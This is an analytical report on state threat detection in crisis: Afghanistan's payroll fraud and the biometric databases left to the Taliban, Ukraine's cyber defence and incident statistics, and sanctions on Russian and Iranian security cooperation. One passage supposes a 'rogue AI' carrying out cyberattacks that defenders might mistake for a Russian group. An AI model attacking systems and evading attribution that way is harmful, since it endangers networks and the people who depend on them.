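Commanders kept men who had died, left or never existed on the payroll and took their wages. Khalid Payenda, the last finance minister, claimed that at least 80% of the 300,000 soldiers and police were such "ghosts", leaving at most 60,000 real people. Several former officers disagreed. Sadat said that a new computerised pay system had solved the problem in the army, and the American command reported that it had recorded fingerprints or other biometric data for about 97% of both forces by June 2021.

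The pay system, APPS, cost $64.8 million and became fully operational for the defence ministry in October 2019, according to SIGAR's *DOD’s Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022). The audit questioned $232 million of salary payments and found 7,100 duplicate and 1,009 invalid identity numbers among 175,195 records, or just under 5%. That share is far below Payenda's figure, but a check on identity numbers would not catch a soldier who had enrolled properly and then deserted.

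On 24 June 2021 the pay system listed 111,850 police, with 96.5% present for duty. On 14 August, when the Taliban held most of the country, it listed 112,924, with 93.5% present. The number recorded as present had fallen by only about 2,400. One official believed 14,000 police were defending Kandahar city, but learned shortly before the end that there were 700. American officials said the pay system did give them the first sign of rising desertions after May. But the pandemic had stopped inspectors from visiting to count the men in person, so the figures depended on commanders who profited from inflating them.

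Real soldiers and police often went unpaid for months, although the United States budgeted $750 million a year for their salaries. A former official said the Taliban offered unpaid police forgiveness and 5,000 afghanis for the journey home, and that when the police left, nearby soldiers assumed there had been a deal and ran too.

### Surrender by telephone

Most provinces fell through negotiation. The Taliban would surround an outpost, cut off its supplies, then telephone the commander or send village elders to promise him safety. A police chief in Wardak province received more than ten such calls before he gave up his command centre in May 2021. In Laghman, elders spent ten days negotiating over seven outposts, and at least 120 soldiers and police handed over their weapons and walked out. In Spin Boldak, on the Pakistani border, some police kept fighting until the Taliban told them over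 loudspeakers that their commanders had surrendered.

An office in Kabul was dedicated to gathering news from every province for the president. Former officials told SIGAR that his advisers filtered what reached him and that people were afraid to bring him bad news. In April the intelligence service, the National Directorate of Security, warned President Ghani that the Americans would announce their withdrawal five days later. His vice-president dismissed the warning as an American plot. Officials had observed, recognised and reported the danger, but the president did not act on it. He announced a national security strategy only on 26 July, eleven days before the first provincial capital fell.

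### The people who left

The United States evacuated, or helped to evacuate, around 124,000 people. Nearly 37,000 of them were potential applicants for the special visas for people who had worked with American or allied forces. The Washington Post reported that more than 30,000 of these had links to the CIA, including former special operatives of the intelligence service. Pilots also flew themselves out, and in the days before Kabul fell, 585 members of the air force reached Uzbekistan and about 191 more escaped to Tajikistan.

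The new government kept many ordinary technicians but lost much of the specialised knowledge, including that of intelligence officers who had spent years following particular networks. The Taliban say that about 4,300 former air force staff joined them, which would be roughly half the force, but only 33 of these were pilots. Some pilots who stayed said they needed a job. SIGAR expected the new government to struggle to find spare parts and fuel for the aircraft it had captured.

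### Four sets of records

Foreign governments had paid for databases to identify the Afghan state's workers and people who threatened it. In March 2022 Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* examined six of these databases through interviews with Afghans who knew the systems, UN staff, foreign researchers and two American officers. The table combines the report's findings on four sets of records with SIGAR's figures.

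| Records | Contents | Size | Access after August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army and police pay system (APPS) | Home address, ethnicity, religion, relatives, and two people who had vouched for each recruit | 175,195 defence ministry records in the audit, and 112,924 police | Disputed |
| Afghan biometric identification system (AABIS) | Fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of soldiers and police | About 97% of both forces, by the American count | Unknown |
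| Electronic identity card (e-Tazkira) | Fingerprints, iris scans, photograph, family, tribe, religion and occupation | Intended for the whole population | The Taliban took over the offices that ran it, but nobody has confirmed how much they could read |
| Handheld American scanners (HIIDE) | Fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and personal details | Several thousand people or more per device, against at least 2.5 million Afghans in the main American database | Some devices captured, main database held elsewhere |

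*The Afghan Biometric Databases Abandoned to the Taliban*, Red Sky Alliance's reprint of an MIT Technology Review investigation, describes Afghan government databases such as the pay system as a greater threat than the captured scanners. A UN employee assumed that the Taliban could open the pay system because they were now the government, and an unnamed former official told a journalist that they had access to it. But a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell, according to technicians at both ministries and a senior employee of Netlinks, the Afghan company that ran the system. The technicians believed that the United States had blocked access and taken the servers out of the country.

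That account is second-hand, but it is probably the better evidence because it comes from people who worked with the system and describes a specific event. If it is right, the Americans protected the people in the files by cutting off the Afghan state's access to its own data. Ukraine, by contrast, moved state data abroad in 2022 to keep using it. The sources also disagree about whether the system was effectively linked to fingerprint records. Human Rights Watch reports that the contractor integrated the biometric data in early 2021, while SIGAR found no effective link. Without one, the Taliban could not have used a prisoner's fingerprint to find his pay file.

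The Afghan government set up its biometric identification system in 2009, with help from the FBI, to keep criminals and Taliban members out of the army and police. The system compared recruits' fingerprints with prison and police records. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the Taliban had access to it. SIGAR later received reports that the Taliban were trying to summon former government employees to open servers containing biometric data. If the reports are accurate, the Taliban could not reach all of the data without help. SIGAR could not determine whether anyone had wiped the networks.

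Staff in seven regional offices could look up people from their own region in the electronic identity card register, and authorised staff in Kabul could look up anyone. Some Afghans had foreseen the danger. A former deputy commander registered as a farmer, and five of the six judges interviewed by Human Rights Watch concealed their profession. These false entries probably gave them some protection, but they also made the register less useful to the government that built it.

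American soldiers used handheld scanners to scan people's eyes and fingers at checkpoints and bases. The older version stored most of its data internally. The newer one relied more on its connection to the main database but still carried profiles of local people who worked on American projects. Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy could be life or death in Afghanistan* reported that, according to military sources who spoke to The Intercept, the Taliban seized some scanners during the takeover. Soldiers may have lost others at any time since 2007. The Conversation's *The Taliban reportedly have control of US biometric devices* cites one report that the Taliban lacked the skill to extract the data, and suggests that Pakistan's intelligence service could help them.

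### Confirmed and feared use

In the clearest case on record, Taliban fighters took a former military commander from his home in November 2021 and held him for 12 days. They scanned his eyes and fingers with a device that he recognised from his own training as a HIIDE, and told him they would kill him if it confirmed that he had been in the military. It found no match, and they let him go. His testimony is good evidence that the Taliban tried to use biometrics, and it suggests that the device could search few records.

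A judge known for her work against domestic violence gave more worrying evidence about a smaller database, the Supreme Court's payroll. After she fled, Taliban members went to her mother's house. She said that only the payroll listed that address, though a neighbour could also have known it. Other judges passed on an account from a Telegram group that fingerprints had helped officials identify and arrest a judge at a passport office in Bamiyan. The evidence about the intelligence service's payroll is an unnamed official's claim that the Taliban "have everything", which Human Rights Watch could not verify.

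The danger was already apparent in 2016 and 2017, when local journalists reported that the Taliban were stopping buses, scanning passengers and killing those they identified as members of the security forces. According to Privacy International's *Afghanistan*, it is unclear where the Taliban got the data. In August 2021 a Taliban commander boasted that his unit was using American scanners to search national databases for journalists and human rights workers. He had an obvious interest in frightening them, so his claim needs independent support.

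The killings are much better documented. In the first ten months of Taliban rule, the UN mission in Afghanistan recorded 160 extrajudicial killings and 178 arrests and detentions of former officials and members of the security forces. SIGAR does not tie any of these cases to a database. The Taliban had simpler ways to find people. Fighters at checkpoints compared faces with lists of names and photographs of former soldiers and police. In 2021 the Taliban had also negotiated with many commanders by telephone and through elders who knew them, and they later targeted some of the men who had surrendered. Informers and neighbours could supply much of the remaining information. However, the checkpoint lists may have been printed from captured data.

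The Taliban also inherited the republic's dependence on technicians. They detained two senior employees of a company that had maintained one of the databases to force it to continue, but it refused. Weiss (2021) wrote for the trade site FindBiometrics that most of the biometric systems had never worked fully and were poorly connected to one another, which could slow the Taliban down. The payroll fraud may also have protected people, because if Payenda was even half right about the ghosts, many of the names in the pay system belonged to people who were dead, gone or invented.

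Still, a file that proves a man is a genuine soldier also identifies him to his enemies, and better files are more dangerous when the state falls. Each pay record endangered the relatives and two character witnesses it named, too. Anyone who stole a copy of the records would have the same list of targets without capturing a ministry. Fear of the databases did harm whether or not the Taliban could read them. A year after the takeover, tens of thousands of Afghans were still in hiding, afraid that digital records would reveal them, according to Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data*.

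Little new public evidence about the Taliban's access to the databases has emerged since Human Rights Watch's interviews and SIGAR's 2023 report. Many of the addresses and telephone numbers must be out of date by 2026. The biometric records will stay dangerous longest because fingerprints and irises do not change, but it is still unclear whether the Taliban can search them.

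## Ukraine: cyber defence that grew during a war

By most accounts, Ukraine's ability to detect and stop computer attacks has improved since Russia's full-scale invasion of 24 February 2022, even as Russian forces shelled or captured its data centres. Ukraine is therefore the main counterexample to the idea that war in itself stops a state from noticing threats. It has faced a far stronger enemy than Afghanistan did, but most of its foreign helpers stayed, whereas the Afghan air force lost most of its foreign mechanics in the spring of 2021, a few months before the state fell in August.

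### The people and the sensors

CERT-UA, the national response team, belongs to the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (SSSCIP). SSSCIP also runs an operations centre that monitors government networks day and night, using sensors that record network traffic and activity on individual computers. According to SSSCIP, the cabinet ordered this system in December 2020, fourteen months before the invasion.

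Each attack that CERT-UA investigates helps it find later ones. Its staff extract the traces an intruder left, foreign partners add traces from their own cases, and software searches the sensor data for matches. In the first half of 2024 the software sorted through billions of events, and analysts checked the suspicious ones by hand and confirmed 525 incidents, according to SSSCIP's *Russian Cyber Operations* for that period. Tools run by the Cyber Incident Response Operations Centre blocked most of them before they did any harm. In 2025 the centre protected more than 46,500 servers and workstations and handled 730 incidents, 339 of which it linked to known groups, according to the State Cyber Protection Centre's *The Cyber Incident Response Operations Centre has published its annual report* (2026).

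Other bodies also defend against cyberattacks. The security service, the SSU, pursues Russian hacking units, the central bank's team handles most attacks on banks, and military units deal with many of their own incidents. The National Security and Defense Council is supposed to coordinate them. SSSCIP admits that the system has no clear hierarchy and that coordination sometimes fails.

*Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026), published by the NATO-accredited centre CCDCOE in Estonia, draws on answers from 39 people at 21 Ukrainian organisations. Many said that personal contacts, often over Signal or WhatsApp, worked better in a crisis than official channels. Warnings can travel quickly this way, but the contact may be lost when either person changes jobs.

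### State data on foreign servers

Russian troops who occupied the southern city of Kherson seized data centres and network equipment there. The Ukrainian government moved its key data to centres in the European Union and the United States, and Amazon carried out some of the transfers. Microsoft set up an encrypted line to the government, staffed it around the clock, and gave technical support worth more than half a billion dollars. One Ukrainian official told NATO CCDCOE researchers that the risk of losing data in the fighting "far outweighs" the risk of storing it abroad.

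Ukraine's cyber defence has come to depend on foreign companies. More than 85% of the organisations in the survey relied heavily on American suppliers, and several experts said that changing supplier would mean rebuilding whole systems. Elon Musk, who controls Starlink, declined to activate it for a Ukrainian operation against Russia's Black Sea fleet. Foreign companies could also cut off Ukraine's access to systems it relies on, as Afghan technicians believed the Americans had done with their army's pay records. So far, most of these companies have had good reason to stay.

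Local offices without central support did much worse. Before May 2022, hackers had infected almost all of Ukraine's military commissariats, the local offices that handle conscription, according to SSSCIP's *Russia's Cyber Tactics* (2023). The agency blamed poor equipment records and the offices' independence from one another. The hackers mainly wanted lists of veterans who had fought in the east between 2014 and 2016, so that Russian forces could arrest them in occupied areas, a danger the Afghan pay files had also carried.

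### The incident count

CERT-UA counts an incident when its staff have documented it and handled it manually. In 2022 it recorded 2,194, while automated systems logged about 7,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine records over 2,000 cyber incidents, even more cyberattacks in 2022* (2023). The table totals SSSCIP's half-yearly figures by severity.

| Year | All incidents | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
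|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,194 | 580 | 417 | 680 | 515 |
| 2023 | 2,543 | 58 | 309 | 2,091 | 84 |
| 2024 | 4,315 | 4 | 55 | 4,127 | 129 |
| 2025 | 5,927 | 1 | 11 | 5,839 | 76 |

SSSCIP's later reports give 1,048 critical and high-level incidents for 2022, 367 for 2023 and 59 for 2024. The 2025 figures add up to 12, with no critical incidents in the second half of the year, while the total number of incidents rose 37%. The 2022 count is uncertain, because SSSCIP's original report gave 1,148 in its foreword and a severity table that adds up to 997. Even starting from 997, the number of critical and high-level incidents fell by about 99% in three years.

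### Why severe incidents became rare

Part of the fall in critical incidents is probably due to a change in how CERT-UA rates or records incidents. In 2022 its analysts used all four severity levels, with between 19% and 31% of incidents at each. By 2025 they rated 98.5% of incidents medium. Better defence or more cautious attackers could explain why critical incidents disappeared, but not why low-level incidents fell by 85% while the total more than doubled. SSSCIP attributes the fall to better defence and a change in Russian strategy.

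The totals for 2023 and 2024 are also not directly comparable, because only the 2024 count includes incidents found by the sensor centre. If all 525 of the centre's incidents in the first half of 2024 were additions, CERT-UA's own caseload fell from 1,463 to 1,214 in that half-year, instead of rising by 19%. SSSCIP also attributes much of the growth in recorded infections to better sensors and to victims asking for help more often, so a rising total is partly good news. But the count misses many attacks on the armed forces, which their own units handle. The SSU, which keeps a separate tally, said it had repelled more than 3,000 attacks in 2025.

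In 2022 the attackers tried to destroy systems, but they later concentrated on stealing information. SSSCIP's *War and Cyber* (2025) attributes the fall in severe incidents partly to this shift and partly to lessons learned and foreign help. The agency's head, Brigadier General Oleksandr Potii, gave three possible reasons for the fall in The Record's *Ukraine’s cyber chief on Russian hackers’ shifting tactics, US cyber aid*. Ukraine might be stopping the attacks, Russia might be short of resources, or "perhaps it still has potential but is waiting." In the Estonian Information System Authority's *Head of SSSCIP*, he said that the number of destructive attacks had not fallen and that defenders now stopped many of them early.

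Some documented cases support him. In February 2025 CERT-UA detected emails with malicious attachments from Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. Its analysts then found similar activity against more than 20 logistics companies and 25 developers of industrial control systems, and the warnings came in time to stop the attack. SSSCIP's *Russian Cyber Operations* for the second half of 2024 describes several "near misses" at critical facilities, and estimates that an attack on the energy sector could now take six to eight months to carry out. That gives defenders more chances to notice it.

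It also gives attackers months of access before anything breaks. In one 2024 case, hackers entered through a flaw in mapping software 20 days after the flaw was disclosed and prepared a destructive operation, undetected, "for an extended period". According to SSSCIP's *Cyber Threats*, attackers moved from quick theft towards lasting access in the second half of 2025, and sometimes returned to old victims who had never fixed the original weakness. The statistics include these intrusions only once someone has found them.

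Ukraine has had a misleading quiet period before. It suffered no large destructive cyberattack between NotPetya in 2017, which spread through Ukrainian accounting software and wrecked computers worldwide, and the start of 2022. Investigators later learned that hackers had already broken into many of the systems they attacked in early 2022, some as early as 2020.

The table therefore supports only the claim that Russia has caused less visible disruption, and the intercepted operations suggest that defenders are partly responsible. The figures cannot show how many intruders are still inside networks, because SSSCIP's severity levels do not record how long each intrusion went unnoticed. SSSCIP also has an interest in the result, since it can present a rising total as better detection and a falling number of severe cases as better defence.

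### Two attacks that succeeded

Between May and September 2023, hackers disrupted at least 11 Ukrainian telecom providers. CERT-UA recognised that the attacks were coordinated, published the technical details, warned the industry and later linked the attacks to Sandworm. On 12 December hackers nevertheless brought down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, whose 25 million users lost phone and internet service for up to a week.

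Detection had worked up to the warning, but CERT-UA does not run Kyivstar's network, and the company did not find or remove the intruders in time. SSSCIP's *Russian Cyber Operations* for the second half of 2023 blames complacency among telecom companies that buy security products and then fail to adapt. That may be right, but SSSCIP had issued a warning and so has a motive to blame the companies. The report also concludes "with high certainty" that Russia coordinated the attack with missile strikes on Kyiv. Its published argument rests mainly on dates, which are weak evidence in a war with frequent strikes.

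The second attack, on 19 December 2024, stopped 14 or 15 state registers run by the justice ministry (SSSCIP gives both numbers). Border guards could not check travel bans, customs officers could not look up companies or vehicle owners, and notaries could not complete property sales. SSSCIP estimates that the attack affected about 15 million people for three weeks. SSSCIP rated one incident in the second half of 2024 as critical, presumably this one. That half-year had fewer severe incidents than any earlier one since the invasion, but it included one of the most damaging attacks of the war.

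Repairing the registers took longer than repairing the phone network, probably because the accuracy of their contents matters more. A mobile network is useful as soon as it carries calls, but a property register that reopens with the wrong owners listed could do more harm than one that stays shut. After the attack, Potii advised keeping backups isolated from the working system. Copies on foreign servers protect data from missiles, but not from an intruder who can reach the copies too.

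Both recoveries were still fast compared with those in the other countries. Sudan's three operators needed about three months to restore service after February 2024, and Khartoum's looted registries may never recover their files. Ukrainian engineers kept physical control of their buildings and could start repairs immediately.

In March 2025 hackers stopped online ticket sales at Ukraine's state railway for several days, but the trains kept running. The Estonian Information System Authority's *War in Ukraine's cyberspace* counts 2025 as the first year since the invasion without a cyberattack that had a major effect on society. It warns against drawing conclusions from one good year, because serious attacks take long, secret preparation.

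### Staff, money and trust

The most quoted estimate of Ukraine's shortage of data protection and cybersecurity specialists is 100,000. In Ukrinform's *Ukraine lacks nearly 100K cybersecurity specialists*, Potii said that the shortage "according to various estimates, may reach 100,000". He did not say who made the estimates or how, so the number is best read as an upper guess. According to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, officials were also still debating who belongs to the "cyber workforce", and one proposal included auditors, lawyers and diplomats. Potii added that universities produce thousands of graduates a year without professional certificates and that a single centre assessed qualifications for the whole country, so some of the missing specialists may exist but have no way to prove their skills.

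Ukraine does have a shortage of cybersecurity staff. SSSCIP says that a lack of money, licensed software and qualified staff slows the repair of known weaknesses. *Unpacking Ukraine’s Future Cyber and Space Forces*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a plan for a civilian cyber reserve to ease a growing wartime shortage. Low public pay, conscription and emigration could all contribute, but Potii's figure doesn't separate their effects. According to *A Global Shortfall of Cyber Workforce*, an academic article, the national cybersecurity strategy gives the problem little attention.

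After the invasion, leading specialists from Ukrainian companies joined the state's cyber defence, and many others volunteered. In Lebanon, by contrast, engineers left the state telephone company for private firms. Nobody has published figures on how many of these Ukrainians have stayed, and their enthusiasm may not last through a long war.

Foreign funding became less certain in 2025, when the US government closed the mission of its aid agency, USAID, in Ukraine. USAID's *Ukraine Cyber Sector Update* (2024) describes a programme the agency had paid for to protect critical infrastructure and train staff. In *Ukraine's enduring cyber defense*, Christopher Burgess, a former CIA officer, expected gaps in training and modernisation and noted that the US government sent nobody to that year's cyber forum in Kyiv. Potii later told The Record that cooperation with the United States continued "at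 nearly the same level".

The two accounts are compatible, because Potii was speaking about technical exchange and Burgess mostly about funding. Potii also needed to keep his partners, and Burgess was predicting harm he could not yet measure. The operations centre, which had announced USAID support in January 2025, found other help and by November was supported by CRDF Global, an American non-profit, according to the State Cyber Protection Centre. Several organisations told the NATO CCDCOE researchers that they had built essential capabilities on donated equipment and software they could not afford on their own.

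In 2023 the government dismissed SSSCIP's head, Yurii Shchyhol, and his deputy, Viktor Zhora, during an investigation into software purchases. Investigators accused them of taking part in a scheme to steal $1.7 million between 2020 and 2022. Potii, the third head since the invasion, says that the agency's procedures and expertise carried it through the changes. The incident figures are consistent with this, but the alleged theft may have damaged trust. By SSSCIP's own account, businesses have little trust in the cybersecurity agencies and don't always report attacks.

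### Why the defence grew

Ukraine had years to prepare against an enemy it knew. Russian hackers have attacked it since 2014 and cut power to some Ukrainian customers in 2015. Officials responded with new laws, a training centre and the sensor system, and began wider reforms in 2021. When the invasion came, CERT-UA already had staff who recognised Sandworm's methods. Lebanon's offices, by contrast, were losing their specialists just as the unfamiliar problems arrived.

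Allies contributed money and information. Microsoft valued its support at more than a hundred times the 2023 budget of Lebanon's telephone operator, though a company's valuation of its own services is not equivalent to cash. Foreign governments and security firms also had a selfish reason to help, because Russia could later use against them whatever it first tried in Ukraine. International associations of cyber incident response teams suspended their Russian members and kept working with Ukraine's.

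Ukraine's chain of command also survived. The government stayed in Kyiv, and foreign companies knew which ministry to call. Yemen's banks had to choose between two supervisors, whereas SSSCIP had no rival in another city threatening to prosecute people who shared data with it. A clear chain of command may matter more than the money, because a donated sensor is of little use if nobody can order a ministry to install it.

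Ukraine had all these conditions at once, so its case cannot show which of them was indispensable. But war need not reduce a state's ability to detect attacks while the state keeps its staff, records, money and authority. National Cyber Security Index's *Ukraine* (2025) ranked the country 19th in the world for national preparedness, using data that officials supplied.

### Known enemies and unfamiliar threats

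In 2025, Ukraine's defenders began tracking about 20 new groups of attackers and found malware that used AI while it ran. In the first half of that year, CERT-UA investigated an attack through flaws in a widely used email program and treated it as a single incident. More cases followed in the second half, and the analysts gave the attackers their own label. Recognising this new threat took analysts with the time to keep an odd case on file and compare it with later ones.

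But almost everything new in that list was a variation on familiar attacks, in which hackers stole data or money or broke systems, mostly for Russia. Analysts could guess what such people wanted. Potii says that changes in Russian politics help him forecast which kinds of attack will come next, and SSSCIP's analysts suggested that a summer lull in 2022 might reflect the holidays of "hackers in uniform". Such reasoning would be useless against a rogue AI, which has no government behind it and does not take holidays. The sensors might still record its traffic, and a large theft of data would look suspicious whoever was responsible. It is less clear whether anyone would recognise that the culprit was not another Russian group, and no Ukrainian case tests this.

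Concentrating on one enemy may also leave other areas exposed. SSSCIP describes private businesses as much less prepared than government bodies, and estimates that hackers had access to an average of 100 companies a month and were stealing money from them. But CERT-UA also detected a Chinese espionage group in early 2024, so its analysts were not looking only for Russians.

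## Russia and Iran: sanctions on software, updates and threat intelligence

Many of the foreign companies and response teams that helped Ukraine in 2022 withdrew from Russia in the same weeks. Iran has lived with similar restrictions for decades. Neither state has collapsed, and both have large intelligence services and officials who know who is in charge. Sanctions have a narrower effect, cutting both countries off from security products, software updates, and colleagues abroad who share threat intelligence.

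### A warning from an Iranian user

In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. With a false certificate for Google, they could pose as Gmail and read people's messages. Serge Droz, a former chair of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the main international association of such teams, described the case in a talk, *Global Incident Response* (2022). He said Google had changed its Chrome browser on 2 August to reject certificates for its own sites that it had not requested. On 27 August an unknown user in Iran asked online why Chrome was showing a strange warning about Gmail.

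Germany's national CERT happened to notice the post, traced the certificate to DigiNotar and told its Dutch counterpart. Investigators then found that the break-in had happened about two months earlier. According to Droz, there were nearly 800,000 recorded uses of the false certificates, most of them in Iran. Microsoft, Google and Mozilla coordinated their response with the Dutch authorities, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request so that officials could replace their certificates first.

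The Iranian victims took no part in these conversations. Droz says American sanctions would have caused legal trouble for most Western security teams if they had talked to them. Browser makers could still protect Iranians by removing DigiNotar from their products, but nobody could easily tell the victims that someone might already have read their mail. Droz suspects the attacker was the Iranian state, though nobody has proved it. If he is right, a warning sent through official channels would have gone to the attacker. This is one practitioner's account, and he names no team that tried to contact a victim and had to stop.

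### How sanctions reach a security team

If a foreign firewall supplier stops selling in Russia, a Moscow company's firewall may keep running after the licence expires, but it will no longer receive signatures for new malware. The company cannot easily pay for a replacement from abroad, because Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022. It may also lose any logs it kept with a foreign cloud provider. An engineer who finds something odd can no longer get help from the supplier, and the national response team may have lost its contacts abroad.

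Most of these losses affect the detection of known threats first. Under sanctions, engineers may stay while their lists go out of date, whereas in Lebanon specialists left and the lists and procedures they had used stayed in the office. A good engineer can still recognise an unfamiliar attack, but has to spend more time on familiar ones that software used to catch.

In July 2019 GitHub, the American site where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with sanctions. It restored full service in Iran in January 2021, after obtaining a licence from the US Treasury. In the eighteen months or so between, Iranian developers could still use public projects but not private ones, so a company that kept its own code there had to move it.

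### What the law forbids and what companies chose

The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, first imposed general restrictions on IT services to Russia in June 2024. Its *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071* forbids Americans to supply anyone in Russia with IT consultancy or design services, or with support or cloud services for software that companies use to manage their business or to design and manufacture products. The table gives examples from the guidance OFAC (2024) published with the rule.

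| Service | Under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|
| A patch for a Russian company's design software | Forbidden |
| Advice to a Russian company on the security of its systems | Forbidden |
| Support for a Russian company's human resources software | Forbidden |
| Off-the-shelf software sold at retail | Outside the rule, though export controls may apply |
| Internet access, domain name services and virtual private networks | Allowed |
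| Cloud software for electronic health records | Allowed |

The rule took effect on 12 September 2024, two and a half years after many Western vendors had left, so it cannot explain their departure. Earlier sanctions already barred sales to some customers, and a vendor that stayed would have had to check each buyer and find a bank willing to accept the payments, so leaving was simpler. The Czech-founded anti-virus company Avast withdrew all its products from Russia and Belarus in March 2022, according to Tech Newsday's *Avast Cybersecurity Firm Suspends Operations In Russia and Belarus* (2022). It also gave Ukrainians its premium products free, which suggests that legal caution was not its only motive.

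Ordinary Russian households lost their anti-virus supplier through a company's decision, but other suspensions followed the law more closely. PECB (2022), a Canadian company that certifies people in information security, suspended work only with clients covered by sanctions. The London Internet Exchange, where networks connect to pass traffic to one another, suspended Megafon and Rostelecom, two of Russia's largest networks, after lawyers advised that British law required it, its chairman told members in an email.

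For Iran, American law is stricter overall but has a wider exemption for personal security. OFAC's *Publication of Iran General License D-1* (2014) announced a general licence, a standing permission that anyone may use without applying, for software and services used in personal communication. According to the U.S. Treasury, its September 2022 successor, D-2, covers anti-virus and anti-malware programs, mobile operating systems and virtual private networks, and no longer requires sellers to verify that a customer's communications are personal. In May 2024 OFAC wrote these permissions into its regulations. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that OFAC also capped the computing power of the laptops and tablets that exporters may send, for fear that someone would link many of them into a powerful computer.

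The licence does not allow American companies to sell these services to the Iranian government or to most Iranians on the US sanctions list, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2022). An American firm may therefore sell an anti-virus program to a student in Tehran, but not to the ministry that runs her university. The licence also excludes business-management software, as OFAC explains.

Companies remain unsure even about receiving warnings. The Hacking Policy Council, a group of technology and security firms, asked OFAC to clarify what its members must do when somebody in a heavily sanctioned country reports a flaw in their software, and whether they may ask follow-up questions. OFAC had already said that the government supports security researchers' work, but companies with their own lawyers still felt the need to ask. This is good evidence of legal doubt, though it doesn't show how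 many reports went unanswered. An Iranian who made the August 2011 complaint today might get a cautious reply or none.

### Foreign updates in Russia

In February 2022, as the invasion of Ukraine began, Russia's national centre for computer incidents told organisations to treat any unexplained failure of critical infrastructure as a computer attack until they found another cause, TASS reported. The instruction reduces the risk of mistaking an attack for a routine failure, a risk that Lebanon's telephone engineers also faced because power failures were so common that one more did not stand out. Following it takes analysts' time, because most failures have ordinary causes, and a state without enough analysts could not keep it up for long.

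In March the same centre advised organisations to turn off automatic software updates. It had some reason for concern. That month the developer of node-ipc, a free software component used in many other programs, added code that overwrote files on computers with Russian or Belarusian internet addresses. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, urged people to pause software updates. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, had also spread through a software update.

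Running an old version is also risky, because attackers can study a security update to find the flaw it repairs, then look for machines that still have the flaw. The longer an office tests an update before installing it, the more time attackers have to do this. The safest policy is probably to test quickly and install urgent fixes first. Later in 2022, the Russian agency for technical information protection published a method for testing security updates. But testing takes engineers and spare machines, which a large bank has and a district hospital usually does not.

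The United States had the same worry about Russian software. The day after the invasion, officials began privately warning American companies about Kaspersky, the Moscow anti-virus firm, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, *U.S. warned firms about Russia's Kaspersky software* (2022). They feared that Russia could send malicious commands through Kaspersky's updates. In June 2024 the US government barred Kaspersky from supplying American customers and imposed sanctions on some of its executives, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). Anti-virus software needs deep access to a computer, so both sides' fear is reasonable, whether or not either government has ever used a commercial anti-virus update in this way.

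In May 2022, a Russian presidential decree barred state bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from using security products from "unfriendly" countries, effective at the start of 2025. After that date, lifting sanctions alone would not restore Western vendors' earlier position in Russia, because many of their former customers could no longer legally use their products.

### Suspension from the response teams' networks

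TF-CSIRT, the European network of response teams, suspended RU-CERT, one of Russia's oldest teams, on 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion of Ukraine. RU-CERT had been accredited since 2005, and TF-CSIRT's directory still listed it as suspended in August 2026. FIRST suspended Russian members in late March 2022. They included the teams of the central bank, Sberbank's subsidiary BI.ZONE and the telecom company Rostelecom, according to CovertAction Magazine, an American magazine hostile to US intelligence agencies. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) called the measure temporary and argued that it undermined the trust the profession depends on.

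Members of FIRST get training and prompt information on new threats and malware, according to *The Ministry of Defence's Cyber Incident Response Center is now a member*, which Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published when its own team joined. A suspended team loses these benefits and also the informal trust between teams. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), a brief for the UN's disarmament research institute, draws on interviews and surveys with 12 national teams, including Russia's, and describes an international system that runs largely on trust. According to the brief, governments damage that trust when they refuse to cooperate with states whose foreign policy they oppose, and teams lose it when experienced staff leave.

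CovertAction Magazine claims that the suspension left all Russian business without timely updates to virus databases. This is wrong or at least badly exaggerated, because anti-virus companies send those updates to their own customers, and Kaspersky did not need FIRST's permission to update its products. The magazine does not measure the harm. Few Russian teams had belonged to FIRST for long. RU-CERT joined in 2002, according to the TF-CSIRT directory, but BI.ZONE became only the third Russian member in December 2016, when FIRST had 369 teams (BI.ZONE, 2017). FIRST has kept growing without the Russian teams, and passed 820 teams in more than 110 countries during 2025, according to SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026).

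Other bodies took similar steps, with uncertain effects. CENTR (2022), Europe's association of national domain registries, suspended the registry for .ru addresses to "safeguard trust". The registry, the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ, replied that its domains would work as before, and they did. CEPT, the association of European telecom administrations, suspended Russia from 18 March 2022. Within days of the decision, the consultancy Access Partnership predicted disruption to Russian communications (*CEPT Suspends Membership of Russian Federation and Belarus*, 2022). The FATF also suspended Russia's membership but still holds it to the international rules on money laundering, according to Ukrinform's *FATF suspends Russia's membership*.

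Within Russia, the exchange of warnings continued. More than 1,700 institutions, including every Russian bank, share information about attacks with the central bank's response team. The team passes on advice, and its network also includes police, telecom operators and anti-virus companies, according to the Bank of Russia's *Financial CERT*. In 2025 it sought the closure of 1,002 phishing sites and had more than 69,000 scam telephone numbers blocked, the Bank of Russia says. These figures show that the team is active, but not how much it missed. They also concern fraud against Russian customers, which a domestic network is well placed to see. Warning of a flaw that criminals first exploit in Brazil is more likely to reach Moscow late.

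Dominioni and Hinkel also found that some national teams answer a request for help only when the incident is spreading to their own users. This suggests that foreign teams would still warn Russia about a worm that could reach their own networks, but would be much less likely to warn it about an intruder in one Russian hospital.

### How many engineers left Russia

In March 2022 the head of a Russian internet industry association told parliament that 50,000 to 70,000 IT workers had already left Russia, and predicted that another 70,000 to 100,000 would leave in April. That prediction is often quoted as if it were a count. In December the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists were outside the country, roughly 10% of the workforce of IT companies, and that 80% of them still worked for Russian firms.

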